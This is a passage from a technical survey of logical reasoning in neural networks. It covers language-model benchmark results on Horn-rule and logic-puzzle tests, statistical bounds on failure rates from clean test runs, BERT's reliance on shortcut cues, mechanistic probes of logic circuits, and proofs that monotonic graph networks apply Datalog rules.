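The gap was clearest in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was nearly perfect at deciding about single facts but produced a correct set less than a quarter of the time. Models trained to reason at length did much better at computing sets than older ones, but none was reliable. On programs for problems such as Sudoku and job scheduling, which Ren and colleagues collected from public sources, the average score for computing a set fell to 8.6%. The best model, o3-mini, scored 26.4%.

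Like Horn rules, about a tenth of the synthetic programs in the computing task contained no negation, although these "positive" programs could still have "or" in a rule's head. The models averaged 56.1% on them and 19.4% on the rest. So most of the difficulty came from features that Horn rules lack, but the models still often failed on positive programs. The average answer set had about 22 facts, and the program already stated about 14 of them. If positive programs were of similar size and errors were independent, a model would need to get each derived fact right only about 93% of the time to reach 56.1%.

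The scores also depend on how the models' replies were converted to a standard format. Ren and colleagues let the models answer freely and used another model, GPT-4o mini, to convert the replies. They suggest that English conclusions are harder to match to the reference answers, which may explain part of DeepSeek R1's drop from 81.7% to 29.7%. This difficulty can't fully explain every model's scores, because Qwen3 14B did much better in English than in formal notation.

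### Newer models and longer reasoning

The models in that study are now old, and many of the logic tests from the same period no longer separate the best systems. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 200 examples from each of several existing tests. All three scored between 98.5% and 100% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, and between 84.5% and 86% on FOLIO. The lower FOLIO scores probably reflect flaws in the test as much as in the models. The paper cites an audit that found 42.5% of FOLIO's formalisations incorrect, and correcting the labels shifted measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

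Harder problems still cause trouble. The puzzles of Berdoz and colleagues come in four levels of difficulty, from trivial ones to ones that are hard for people. They reported these accuracies in 2026, in percent:

| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8 | 69.5 | 58.1 | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1 | 53.3 | 44.8 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 1.0 |
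| Qwen3 235B | 69.5 | 44.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 |

All these figures are whole multiples of 1/105, which suggests that each level had five instances of each of the 21 puzzles. GPT-5's 5.7% would then be six puzzles. Kimi K2 wrote about 61,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per hard puzzle, three times as many as GPT-5, but solved almost none. Solving the puzzles requires long chains of sound steps, although they are not Horn problems, since their constraints often leave several possibilities open.

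The open models' reasoning can be read, so Berdoz and colleagues measured how focused it was. Their method treats the graph of claims as a network carrying a fixed quantity of water. The water starts at the claims that rest on no earlier claim, flows from premises to conclusions, and divides equally wherever a claim has several successors. The efficiency score is 1 if the flow is as concentrated as it would be over just the claims that make up the solution, and 0 if it spreads evenly over every claim in the graph.

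Reasoning with higher efficiency contained a larger share of correct claims, and its first mistake came deeper in the graph. Part of the link between efficiency and correctness may follow from the definition of efficiency, because dead ends lower the score and wrong claims are often dead ends. Efficiency had no significant relation to length. Longer reasoning mostly contained more checking of a solution already found, so a model that writes more is not necessarily deriving more.

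*HyperLogic* contains the strongest results for recent models. Each of the 195 problems in its basic set consists of a situation described in Chinese and several questions about it, such as which cases are possible and how many there are. The models had to answer without tools. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly and the percentage of problems with every question answered correctly.

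| Model (tested in 2026) | Questions | Whole problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6 | 77.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9 | 74.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 81.6 | 57.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82.9 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.2 | 51.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 67.2 | 45.6 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 73.2 | 44.6 |

On a second set of 100 problems with many more possibilities to consider, no model got more than 16% right without tools.

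Not every wrong answer here is a logical mistake. GLM-5.3, for example, reached its output limit without a readable answer in 99 of 585 attempts. The ranking may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, because they translated the problems into the formal versions from which solvers computed the reference answers. If one of them misread a problem the same way when translating it and when answering it, its wrong answer could be marked correct. A human expert reviewed the translations to prevent this.

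### Omissions or unsupported conclusions?

Overall accuracy doesn't show whether models tend to miss conclusions or to invent them. The most direct test would be to have current language models list every fact that follows from a set of Horn rules, and then to count both kinds of error. There appears to be no such study from 2026, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

Much of it points to omissions. When Ren and colleagues asked in 2025 whether a fact was true, false or unknown, the correct answer was "unknown" 26.6% of the time, but the 14 models answered "unknown" 47.2% of the time on average. They rarely confused true with false. They were also bad at noticing omissions in someone else's answer. They accepted 39% of the proposed sets from which one fact was missing, and were better at spotting sets in which a fact had been altered or added. (Some of those changes were probably easier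 to spot, because they introduced a name or predicate that looked out of place.)

A single omission can still produce a false answer. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that had to work out how many "ashen frosts" a big fox has in a celestial garden. A big fox starts with seven. The garden makes it starve, starving makes it lose three "forbidden voids", and it loses two ashen frosts with each void, which leaves one. The model applied only the rule about the starting number and answered seven. Horn rules only add facts, so stopping early would leave the list of facts incomplete, but every fact on it would be true.

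*HyperLogic* seems to add to the evidence for omissions. For six of the seven models, failing to list a valid case was 2.4 to 3.6 times as common as listing an invalid one. Only GPT-5.6 Sol's errors were about evenly split, at 23% and 27% of its total. (Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, classified the errors.)

But leaving out a valid case can lead to an unsound conclusion about the facts, and adding an invalid one can lead to a missed fact. For the player who has only a sheep, four sets of items are compatible with the recipes, and only {A, B, C} lacks the fishing rod, F. Someone who overlooks that set will conclude, without support, that the player has a fishing rod. Someone who wrongly adds {A, B} will no longer find the string, C, in every set, and so will fail to conclude that the player has it.

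Which description fits the models depends on why they left cases out. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models rule out possibilities too early, which would be a failure of soundness. A model might instead have stopped searching without concluding that nothing else was possible. Claude Opus 5's results give some support to this second explanation. On the hardest third of the problems, its median reasoning length was about 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. GLM-5.3 and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro reasoned longer when they were wrong, so early stopping can't be the general explanation.

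Vompa and Tammet (2026) show that in small transformers the balance also depends on the training data. At first, their networks more often accepted statements that did not follow than rejected ones that did. In the randomly generated training problems, provable statements tended to appear more often in the problem, and those problems tended to have more rules, so a network could do fairly well by counting occurrences and rules. Vompa and Tammet then added pairs of nearly identical problems with opposite answers. This made counting almost useless, and unsupported conclusions no longer dominated. It is therefore probably too simple to claim that neural networks in general mostly omit valid conclusions or mostly invent unsupported ones.

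A test of yes-or-no questions can measure the balance between unsupported conclusions and omissions if it has enough questions with each answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which each problem has 4 to 128 Horn rules over invented words. The goal can be derived in half the problems. In the other half, a rule still has the goal as its head, but the derivation breaks at one point. A wrong "yes" is an unsupported conclusion, and a wrong "no" is an omission. The rules appear in two wordings, "If a and b, then c" and "c holds whenever a and b hold", and a model gets credit only if it answers correctly under both. Problems with more rules also have longer proofs and different distractors, so if accuracy fell as the number of rules grew, the test wouldn't show which of these differences caused it.

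## What does a good test score leave unproved?

A reasoner with a perfect test score can still fail in many ways. The specification requires the right output for every possible input, but the test covers only some inputs, drawn in one particular way, and checks only the outputs.

### How far clean tests bound the failure rate

If a reasoner fails on a fraction p of the inputs that a tester draws from, the chance of seeing no failures in N independent tests is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after N tests without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N. For 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.1%.

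A failure rate of 0.1% may be fine in a game, but a system that applies rules a million times a day would make 1,000 errors daily. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. The tests also have to be independent. If 3,000 questions come from 30 templates, and the system tends to get questions from the same template all right or all wrong, the test provides little more evidence than 30 independent questions would, and the bound is about 10%.

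Some published tests are much smaller than this. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the sixteen open-weight models scored at or near 100% on chains of up to 64 steps, and several did so at 128. One model scored 70% at 128 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 48% to 86%, the interval that 20 trials would give. If each perfect score also rests on 20 trials, it shows only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

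Real failure rates can easily be too low for such a test to detect. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, linking items through chains of equivalences, made errors about 0.04% of the time at depth three and 0.78% at depth seven. At depth three, a tester would need about 7,500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one error. At depth seven, a test of 100 questions would show no errors 46% of the time. A constant error rate per step would slightly more than double the errors between these depths, but they rose almost twentyfold, so an error-free result on short chains is a poor basis for predicting results on longer ones.

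Testing every input is possible only in small cases. With the four crafting recipes fixed, there are 64 starting states, and a tester can run them all. If the rules are part of the input, six statements allow 64 bodies and 6 heads, which makes 384 rules. Any selection of these is a rule set, so there are 2³⁸⁴ rule sets, or about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. Half of the 384 rules are trivial, like A ∧ B → A, but excluding them still leaves 2¹⁹² sets, about 6 × 10⁵⁷. Many of those have the same consequences, but a tester can't skip them because a network might treat two equivalent rule sets differently.

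### The same problems, drawn differently

The 3/N bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this restriction matters. Zhang and Li's team trained BERT to say whether a query follows from facts and Horn rules written in template English. Each problem had 5 to 30 statements, up to four times as many rules, and a reasoning depth of up to six. Each rule's body had one to three statements. In one problem, Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the dozens of rules include "If lonely, then tame", "If tame, then friendly" and "If friendly, then dull". The query is whether Alice is dull, which follows in three steps.

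Drawing uniformly from all such problems would give poor coverage, because over 99.99% of them have the maximum of 30 statements and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues used two other methods:

- Rules first: choose the numbers of statements, facts and rules at random, fill in random facts and rules, and run forward chaining to find the answer.
- Labels first: decide at random which statements will be true, then choose random facts and rules that agree with this decision.

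Both methods can produce any problem in the space and differ only in how often each problem comes up. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method and set some aside for testing. The table gives percent accuracy by depth.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
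| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

A network that had learned forward chaining would do equally well whichever method produced the problems. These networks were nearly perfect on the kind of problem they were trained on, but sometimes barely better than chance on the other kind. Networks trained on both kinds did well on both, but their accuracy fell sharply again on a variant of the labels-first method that creates more alternative proofs.

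BERT had enough capacity for the task. Zhang and colleagues prove, again with hand-picked weights, that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem in the space that needs at most n − 2 steps. The first layer parses the text, the last reads off the answer, and each layer in between performs one step of forward chaining. In each step, three attention heads look up the truth values of the statements in a rule's body. If the body has fewer than three statements, padding that always counts as true fills the remaining places. Each head returns at least 0.8 for a true statement and at most 0.2 for any other, so three true statements add up to at least 2.4 and any other combination adds up to at most 2.2. The feedforward part makes the rule's conclusion true if the sum is above a threshold between those two values. When Zhang and colleagues built the 12-layer version in code, it solved every problem.

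The model had instead learned statistical cues. Adding a rule never removes a conclusion, so a random problem with more rules is more likely to have the answer "yes". Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "yes" for half of those with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. The number of facts is a similar cue, and so is average rule length, since a rule with a short body applies more easily. These cues come from the logic, so problems generated in almost any natural way will contain them.

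To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues made a balanced set by removing problems until this number no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The network trained on the original rules-first problems scored 95.5% at depth six on original test problems but 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this drop. Their claim is slightly too strong, because a network trained on balanced problems also scored lower on them (94.4%) than on the original ones (97.0%), so the balanced problems are probably harder in themselves. But balanced training also raised accuracy on labels-first problems at depth six from 57.3% to 68.1%, so relying on the number of rules had probably lowered the network's accuracy.

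Removing many cues at once soon becomes impractical. Of the problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "yes", so balancing the answers means generating at least 5.5 times as many problems and discarding most of the "yes" cases. Fixing the average rule length and the number of rules as well can raise the share of "yes" answers to 99.1% and the factor to 55.6.

Vompa and Tammet had more success with their pairs of nearly identical problems that have opposite answers. Adding these pairs cut the answer's correlation with the number of rules from 0.28 to 0.02, and its correlation with how often the queried statement appears from 0.43 to 0.08. They then trained on rules-first problems and tested on labels-first problems of the same size and depth. The pairs improved direct answers by about seven points if the network had also learned to write derivations, but had no clear effect otherwise. So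 removing known cues helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the right function.

BERT had to answer in a single pass. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that letting a model write out its steps is not enough to solve the problem, even though each step is simple. A model that sees all its earlier text can fit the training data by relying on words outside the current subtask, and it then fails when those words change. This can happen even if the model could represent the correct rule, because training favours the simpler shortcut. They propose solving each subtask in a separate context that contains nothing else.

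A test can also use combinations of logical operators that were missing from the training data. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), networks had to find truth values that satisfy a formula, after training on data that contained every operator but left out certain combinations. The results cast doubt on whether transformers can learn to treat negation systematically from data alone.

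### Do newer models have the same problem?

Outsiders don't know which logic problems a commercial model was trained on, so they can't exactly repeat the BERT experiment on it. They can still vary the problems and check whether a high score stays high.

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested eight reasoning models on 2,400 problems. Prolog is a programming language based on Horn rules. In these problems, only one rule could establish any given kind of conclusion, so the models never had to choose between rules. Half the queries were unprovable because the generator had altered one fact. All eight models were nearly perfect at shallow depths, but beyond depth ten most scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 did best, but its score fell to 67% at depth 20.

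Deeper problems were also longer, with a median of 133 tokens at depth zero and 62,000 at depth 22. To separate the effects of length and depth, Al-Negheimish and colleagues asked four open models questions of different depths about the same text. When a question only required looking up a fact, the models averaged 99% with short texts but 86% with texts of about 2,600 tokens. With the length held constant, accuracy still fell to 68% at depth ten. A test that varies only length or only depth can therefore miss a weakness.

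Much smaller models handled 64 steps in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, but that test used clean linear chains. The Prolog rules behind these results typically had two statements in the body, so each level could double the number of things to check. Handling 64 steps on one family of problems therefore doesn't show that a model can do so on another.

The Prolog failures are weaker evidence than BERT's that a model has learned the wrong function, because BERT failed on problems no larger than those in its training data. The newer models may have failed because they ran out of output tokens. Most had a limit of 64,000, and the two Qwen3.5 models often reached their limit before answering. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that a higher limit might improve the scores. Later versions of these models might also score better.

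In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) generalize from failures like BERT's, arguing that developers who want reliable deduction should aim for "exact learning", which means being correct on every well-formed input, instead of a high average score. A system meets this standard only if it does well under every possible distribution of inputs, because if it fails on even one input, some distribution presents only that input. They also prove that, even for some simple classifiers, ordinary statistical training needs an impractically large number of examples to achieve exact learning unless someone tailors the learner and the data to the task.

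For Horn rules, the standard is at least well defined, since every input has a correct answer. But it doesn't distinguish a reasoner that fails on one of the 2³⁸⁴ rule sets from one that fails on half of them. If inputs always come from the same source as the tests, a bound on the failure rate is usually more useful. Xue and colleagues show that one can construct inputs on which accurate reasoners violate each of the three properties, so such a bound gives little protection against hostile users.

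### Many functions fit the same answers

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Their past sums all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", a function that gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past answers therefore don't settle whether they should say that 68 plus 57 is 125 or 5. Kripke asks what it is to mean addition by "plus", but anyone who tests a reasoner faces a practical version of the same problem.

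Some networks behave like quus. The hand-built transformer with weights for at most 100 rows matches forward chaining on every input within that limit, but can go wrong on longer ones. The hand-built BERT with 12 layers is correct for up to ten steps but has no layer for an eleventh. No test within these limits can distinguish either network from forward chaining.

A more extreme case is a lookup table that stores the correct next state for each of the 64 possible states under the four crafting recipes. It would meet the specification completely without applying any rules. That would be enough for someone who wants only correct outputs and will never change the recipes.

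How a network reaches its answers matters when the tests cover only a sample of the inputs. A stored table has no answer for an input it doesn't contain, while a program that does forward chaining can still work one out. Knowing which of these a network resembles therefore gives evidence about how it will handle untested inputs. The size of the table also gives some evidence about the mechanism. A table for all rule sets over six statements would need 64 × 2³⁸⁴ rows, too many to store, so a network that was right on all of them would have to compute its answers somehow. But a good score on a sample doesn't show that the network is right on all of them.

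Correct answers can also come from bad reasoning. At depth 22, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the 100 unprovable queries. According to Al-Negheimish and colleagues, its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 of these cases. In 21 it named other facts that were provable, and in the rest it gave no reason or only a vague one. These numbers are rough, because a summary may omit things that the model worked out and a language model did the classification. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose full reasoning is open to inspection, is a clearer case. It correctly rejected 91 of the unprovable queries but identified the missing fact in only 11% of them. It also rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries, so always answering "no" would have produced much the same results.

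### Looking inside the network

Examining the numbers inside the network is a more direct way to study the mechanism. Xue and colleagues did this with the GPT-2 models they had fine-tuned on crafting prompts. They trained a linear probe to read the final proof state from the 768 numbers that each of the 12 layers computes for the last token. For each item, the probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, and the sign of the sum predicts whether the player can make that item. The probes predicted the state accurately with 32 to 256 possible items, and they did better in deeper layers and with fewer items. Xue and colleagues take this as support for treating proof states as strings of zeros and ones, but they call the connection between their theory and language models "only correlational".

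The result is weaker evidence of rule-following than it may seem. Xue and colleagues applied the probes after the model had finished writing its reasoning, when the text already listed the items the model had derived. The probes may therefore have detected only which words appeared in the text. Probes that predicted each conclusion before the model wrote it would be more informative. A probe also learns from examples, so it might infer one item from others that usually accompany it. And even if the numbers encode the proof state, the model may not use it to decide what to write.

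Testing whether a model uses some internal information requires changing that information. *A Implies B* (2024) does this for problems such as "A or B implies C. D implies E", followed by the truth values of A, B and D and a question about C. The researchers ran a model on two versions of a prompt that asked about different statements. They then copied the output of individual attention heads from one run into the other to see which ones moved the answer. In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads mattered most, and they fell into four groups:

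- heads that locate the rule the question is about,
- heads that carry this information to the place where the answer begins,
- heads that find the relevant facts,
- heads that choose the answer.

When only these 13 heads received the normal information and all others kept their values from the other prompt, the model retained 94% of its usual preference for the right answer. Leaving out any one group removed most or all of that preference.

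This is good evidence that the model solves such problems in steps, but it does not use forward chaining. Most of the relevant activity begins only after the model reads the question, and the model then works back from the question to a rule and its facts. Despite this orderly mechanism, Gemma-2-9B wrote the right proof only about 83% of the time. Three-layer transformers trained specifically on this task were nearly perfect, but their steps were much harder to separate. How easily researchers can understand a mechanism is therefore a poor guide to its reliability.

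In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied four models on 11 kinds of logical rule. The facts had most influence in early layers, the formula in middle layers and the question in late ones, even when the formula came before the facts. In Qwen3-14B, disabling 64 heads that retrieve facts cut the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while disabling 64 heads with no assigned role had almost no effect. The roles were less distinct in other models. In Mistral-7B, for instance, disabling heads with no assigned role also did a lot of damage.

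Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts for which a model answered both correctly. With the facts placed first, these made up about 76% of the pairs for the Qwen3 models but only 35% for Mistral-7B and 38% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, so some of the weaker models' correct pairs may have been lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues also point out that their findings don't cover how the models fail, which a tester would most like to know.

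Both studies used short prompts that need only one or two steps. An attention head that finds the right rule among two may not find it among a hundred. Without a proof from the weights, we can't rule out that the mechanism, like the answers, changes on untested inputs.

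## Can the properties be proved of a trained network?

The properties can be proved for some networks. If a graph network has only non-negative weights and combines neighbours by sum or maximum, running it on a few tiny databases can prove that it applies a given rule in every database, however large. Ordinary training hardly ever produces such a network, and transformers that read their rules from a prompt lack the features this method relies on.

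### Rules with variables, and a reversed vocabulary

The crafting recipes describe a single player. A database describes many things at once, so its rules need variables:

Owns(x, y) ∧ Sheep(y) → HasWool(x)

One example is the rule that anyone who owns a sheep has wool. It derives HasWool(Ann) from Owns(Ann, Dolly) and Sheep(Dolly). Rules like this belong to Datalog, a rule language without function symbols.

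Let N(D) be the facts that a network N predicts from a database D, and P(D) the heads that a set of rules P derives from D in one round. Researchers who study graph networks usually start with a trained network and look for rules that describe it. They therefore apply the words "sound" and "complete" to the rules, which reverses their meaning for the network:

| Term in this literature | Condition, for every database D | Property of the network |
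|---|---|---|
| P is sound for the network | P(D) ⊆ N(D) | Maximality with respect to P |
| P is complete for the network | N(D) ⊆ P(D) | Soundness with respect to P |
| P is equivalent to the network | P(D) = N(D) | Both |

Every rule counts as "sound" for a network that predicts every possible fact, although such a network is the standard example of an unsound reasoner. Saying that the network always applies the rule is clearer than calling the rule "sound".

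Monotonicity over steps fits the same scheme. P(D) contains only the heads of rules, so a network that never drops a HasWool fact always applies the rule HasWool(x) → HasWool(x). If P contains such a copying rule for every kind of fact, "complete for the network" also matches the stepwise definition of soundness, which allows facts that were already present.

In 2024, Morris and colleagues showed that a proof for one round is enough. If the network predicts everything P derives in one round, it also predicts everything P derives after any number of rounds, with each system working from its own previous output.

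### A check on tiny databases

The check requires that the network's predictions not depend on what things are called, which is true of graph networks by design. The output being checked must also be monotone, meaning that adding facts to the input never removes a prediction.

To check a rule with two variables, take two made-up names, a and b, and replace the variables with them in every possible way. This gives four databases that contain only the rule's body. Two of them are mirror images of the others, which leaves

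D₁ = {Owns(a, b), Sheep(b)}

D₂ = {Owns(a, a), Sheep(a)}

The network always applies the rule if and only if it predicts HasWool(a) from both. D₂ includes a sheep that owns itself because the rule allows x and y to be the same thing. Adding the condition x ≠ y to the body would remove D₂.

Two databases are enough. Any database in which the rule applies, say to Ann and Dolly, contains a copy of D₁ under other names. If the network predicts the head from D₁, it also predicts it from the copy, and adding the remaining facts cannot remove the prediction. If the network fails on D₁ or D₂, that database is itself a counterexample. The check therefore always gives the right answer. A rule with three variables requires five databases up to renaming, and one with four requires fifteen.

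Suppose a one-layer network counts the sheep each thing owns and predicts HasWool if the count is at least 1. The count is 1 in both databases, so the network passes both checks and, because it is monotonic, applies the rule on every farm. If training also gives it a weight of −1 for each wolf owned, it still passes both checks but no longer predicts wool for someone who owns one sheep and one wolf. Passing both checks therefore doesn't prove that a non-monotonic network applies the rule on every farm.

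Proving monotonicity requires examining the weights. Morris and colleagues call an output "safe" if only non-negative weights affect it in any layer. They also use a finer classification, in which an output can be "increasing" even though it involves negative weights. For example, if extra facts can only lower a value, then multiplying it by a negative weight gives a result that extra facts can only raise. The check works for any output that extra facts can never lower, even if the network's other outputs behave differently.

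### From a network to an equivalent program

Checking rules one at a time can show that a network derives everything the rules require. Showing that it derives nothing more takes a set of rules that accounts for all its predictions. In *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023) prove that such a set exists for every network in a broad class of monotonic networks, and that a program can compute it from the network's weights.

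A sum over neighbours seems to stand in the way, because a vertex can have any number of neighbours while a rule has a fixed number of variables. But the network only compares its final sums with a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 1, the smallest non-zero weight is 0.25, the smallest non-zero value a neighbour can have is 1, and there is no bias term. Four contributing neighbours are then always enough, and a fifth can't change the prediction. In general, the number of neighbours that matter in the last layer is at most

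C = (β − b) / (w · ε), rounded up

where β is the sum needed to reach the threshold, b the smallest bias, w the smallest non-zero weight and ε the smallest non-zero value of a neighbour. Tena Cucala and colleagues compute a similar number for each earlier layer.

An output of a two-layer network thus depends on a limited number of neighbours, and on a limited number of their neighbours. The facts about these neighbours form a tree, which can serve as the body of a rule. Conditions such as y ≠ z let a rule express counts, as in "owns at least two sheep". The procedure lists every tree-shaped rule up to the maximum size and keeps those that pass the check. The resulting program makes exactly the same predictions as the network. It contains only rules that passed the check, so it derives nothing that the network does not predict. For any prediction of the network, the facts it depends on unfold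 into the body of a rule that passes the check, so the program derives that prediction too.

In principle, this is enough to decide whether the network is sound for a given set of written rules. For each extracted rule, one builds the tiny databases from its body and runs the written rules on them. The network is sound in the stepwise sense if one round always produces the head, or the head was already in the body. It is sound in the looser sense if forward chaining to the closure always produces the head.

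In practice, there are far too many candidate rules to check them all. Suppose a two-layer network uses maximum instead of sum, and has one relation and six properties in every layer. The largest rule bodies have 85 variables: one at the root, up to 12 neighbours, and up to 6 neighbours for each of those. Each variable can have any of 64 combinations of properties, so there are about 10¹⁵³ ways to fill in that one shape, before removing duplicates that differ only in order. Tena Cucala and colleagues claim only that extraction is possible in principle. Experiments have so far checked short rules. These checks can establish that a network applies those rules, but not that it derives nothing else.

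For any set of tree-shaped rules without ≠, Tena Cucala and colleagues also give weights that make a network predict exactly what one round of applying those rules derives. The network meets all the requirements if the set includes the copying rules.

### High accuracy, but no rule that always applies

Morris and colleagues tested what ordinary training produces. They used R-GCN, a popular graph network for predicting missing facts, with two layers and ten random seeds. To know which rules the network should learn, they took an existing database of relations between words (from WordNet) and one of general knowledge (from Freebase), applied simple rules to them, and added the consequences. "Hierarchy" rules turn one relation into another, R(x, y) → S(x, y), and "symmetry" rules reverse a relation, R(x, y) → R(y, x). The "super-hierarchy" data contain many more consequences of hierarchy rules,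 to make learning as easy as possible. The researchers used one tenth of the enlarged training data as prediction targets.

The table compares standard training with a version that sets negative weights to zero after every update. All figures are percentages.

| Data | Standard accuracy | Non-negative accuracy | Added rules that the non-negative network always applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 98.9 | 98.8 | 100 |
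| WordNet, symmetry | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| WordNet, super-hierarchy | 99.7 | 99.7 | 98 |
| Freebase, hierarchy | 92.2 | 97.5 | 54 |
| Freebase, symmetry | 94.0 | 98.1 | 91 |
| Freebase, super-hierarchy | 98.9 | 99.7 | 52 |

For every Datalog rule, including the added ones, there were inputs on which the networks with standard training failed to apply it. The proof uses a property of outputs that Morris and colleagues call being unbounded. In the example with wolves, someone with one sheep and d wolves gets the value 1 − d, which falls without limit as d grows. An output is unbounded if some pattern of facts along a path into it has a negative effect that grows with the number of copies of the pattern. For any rule with that output as its head, one can start with the rule's body and attach copies of the pattern until the network stops predicting the head, even though the rule still applies.

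Morris and colleagues searched for such patterns by trying 1,000 random ones for each network. One harmful pattern proves that an output is unbounded, and they found one for every output of every standard network. This result is less surprising given that ordinary training leaves both positive and negative weights.

The result doesn't tell us how often the networks fail on realistic data. A counterexample may need an implausible number of extra neighbours. It may also be a graph that no actual database produces, which can happen when vertices stand for pairs of things, as they must when this network predicts relations. The networks are still highly accurate on the test data. But someone who keeps adding facts to a database can't rely on any rule to keep working, and a test set of ordinary facts would probably not reveal this.

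### What removing negative weights costs

Removing negative weights didn't hurt accuracy in the table above, because all the added rules were monotone. Morris and colleagues also made data with rules that have exceptions, of the form R(x, y) ∧ not S(y, z) → T(x, y). Here a new fact about S can remove a conclusion about T, so a fully monotone network cannot represent the rule.

They then tried intermediate versions, which set the smallest weights to zero after each pass through the training data. The procedure stops when the share of outputs that extra facts can only raise or leave unchanged exceeds 0%, 25% or 50%. On WordNet data with a mixture of hierarchy rules and rules with exceptions, the percentages were:

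| Training | Accuracy | Monotone outputs | Added monotone rules always applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0% | 79.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Above 25% | 71.1 | 27 | 8 |
| Above 50% | 69.6 | 55 | 30 |
| No negative weights | 66.9 | 100 | 52 |

Morris and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and the number of rules one can extract. For example, on another mixed dataset, the network without negative weights found 85% of the true facts, but only 59% of its predictions were right. It had apparently learned the rules but ignored their exceptions.

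The trade-off depends on the data. One benchmark comes from NELL, a knowledge base built from web pages, and has no added rules with exceptions. On this benchmark, accuracy rose from 60% with standard training to 92% without negative weights. Part of that gain may be an artifact of how the experiment set the prediction threshold, since few validation examples were useful for choosing it. On a similar WordNet benchmark, accuracy rose only from 94% to 95%.

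These networks could predict a relation between two things only if the input already linked them. Many systems avoid this limit with a scoring function, which takes the final numbers for two vertices and returns a score for each possible relation between them. Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau (2025), in *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions*, extended the finite check to such systems. One scoring function, RESCAL, computes

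score = hᵀ M t

where h and t are the two vertices' numbers and M is a learned matrix for the relation. If the graph network is monotone and M has no negative entries, extra facts can't lower the score, so the check works as before. It can't work for TransE, which scores a relation by how close h plus a fixed vector lies to t. Raising h can move the two closer together or further apart.

The accuracy of RESCAL with a two-layer maximum network, averaged over five seeds, was as follows, in percent:

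| Data | Unrestricted | Monotone | Added monotone rules always applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet, hierarchy | 92.7 | 88.6 | 60 |
| WordNet, symmetry | 96.1 | 94.3 | 92 |
| WordNet, mixed with exceptions | 78.0 | 73.2 | 40 |
| Freebase benchmark | 58.8 | 91.0 | no added rules |
| WordNet benchmark | 91.5 | 95.8 | no added rules |
| NELL benchmark | 58.9 | 70.6 | no added rules |

The 2025 paper's conclusion that monotonicity does not harm performance in most cases seems too generous. Accuracy depends on the chosen threshold. The area under the precision-recall curve does not, and it was much lower for the monotone versions, falling from 0.96 to 0.61 on the Freebase benchmark. That drop is too large to ignore, even though the areas come from validation data and the accuracies from test data, so the two are not directly comparable.

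The same experiments show that a long list of "sound" rules can be a sign of a poor model. A monotone network with another scoring function, NAM, always applied 176,836 of the 186,592 possible NELL rules with two body statements, or 95%. It found every true fact in the test, but only 52% of its predictions were right, so it was close to a model that asserts everything.

### When applying one rule forces false conclusions

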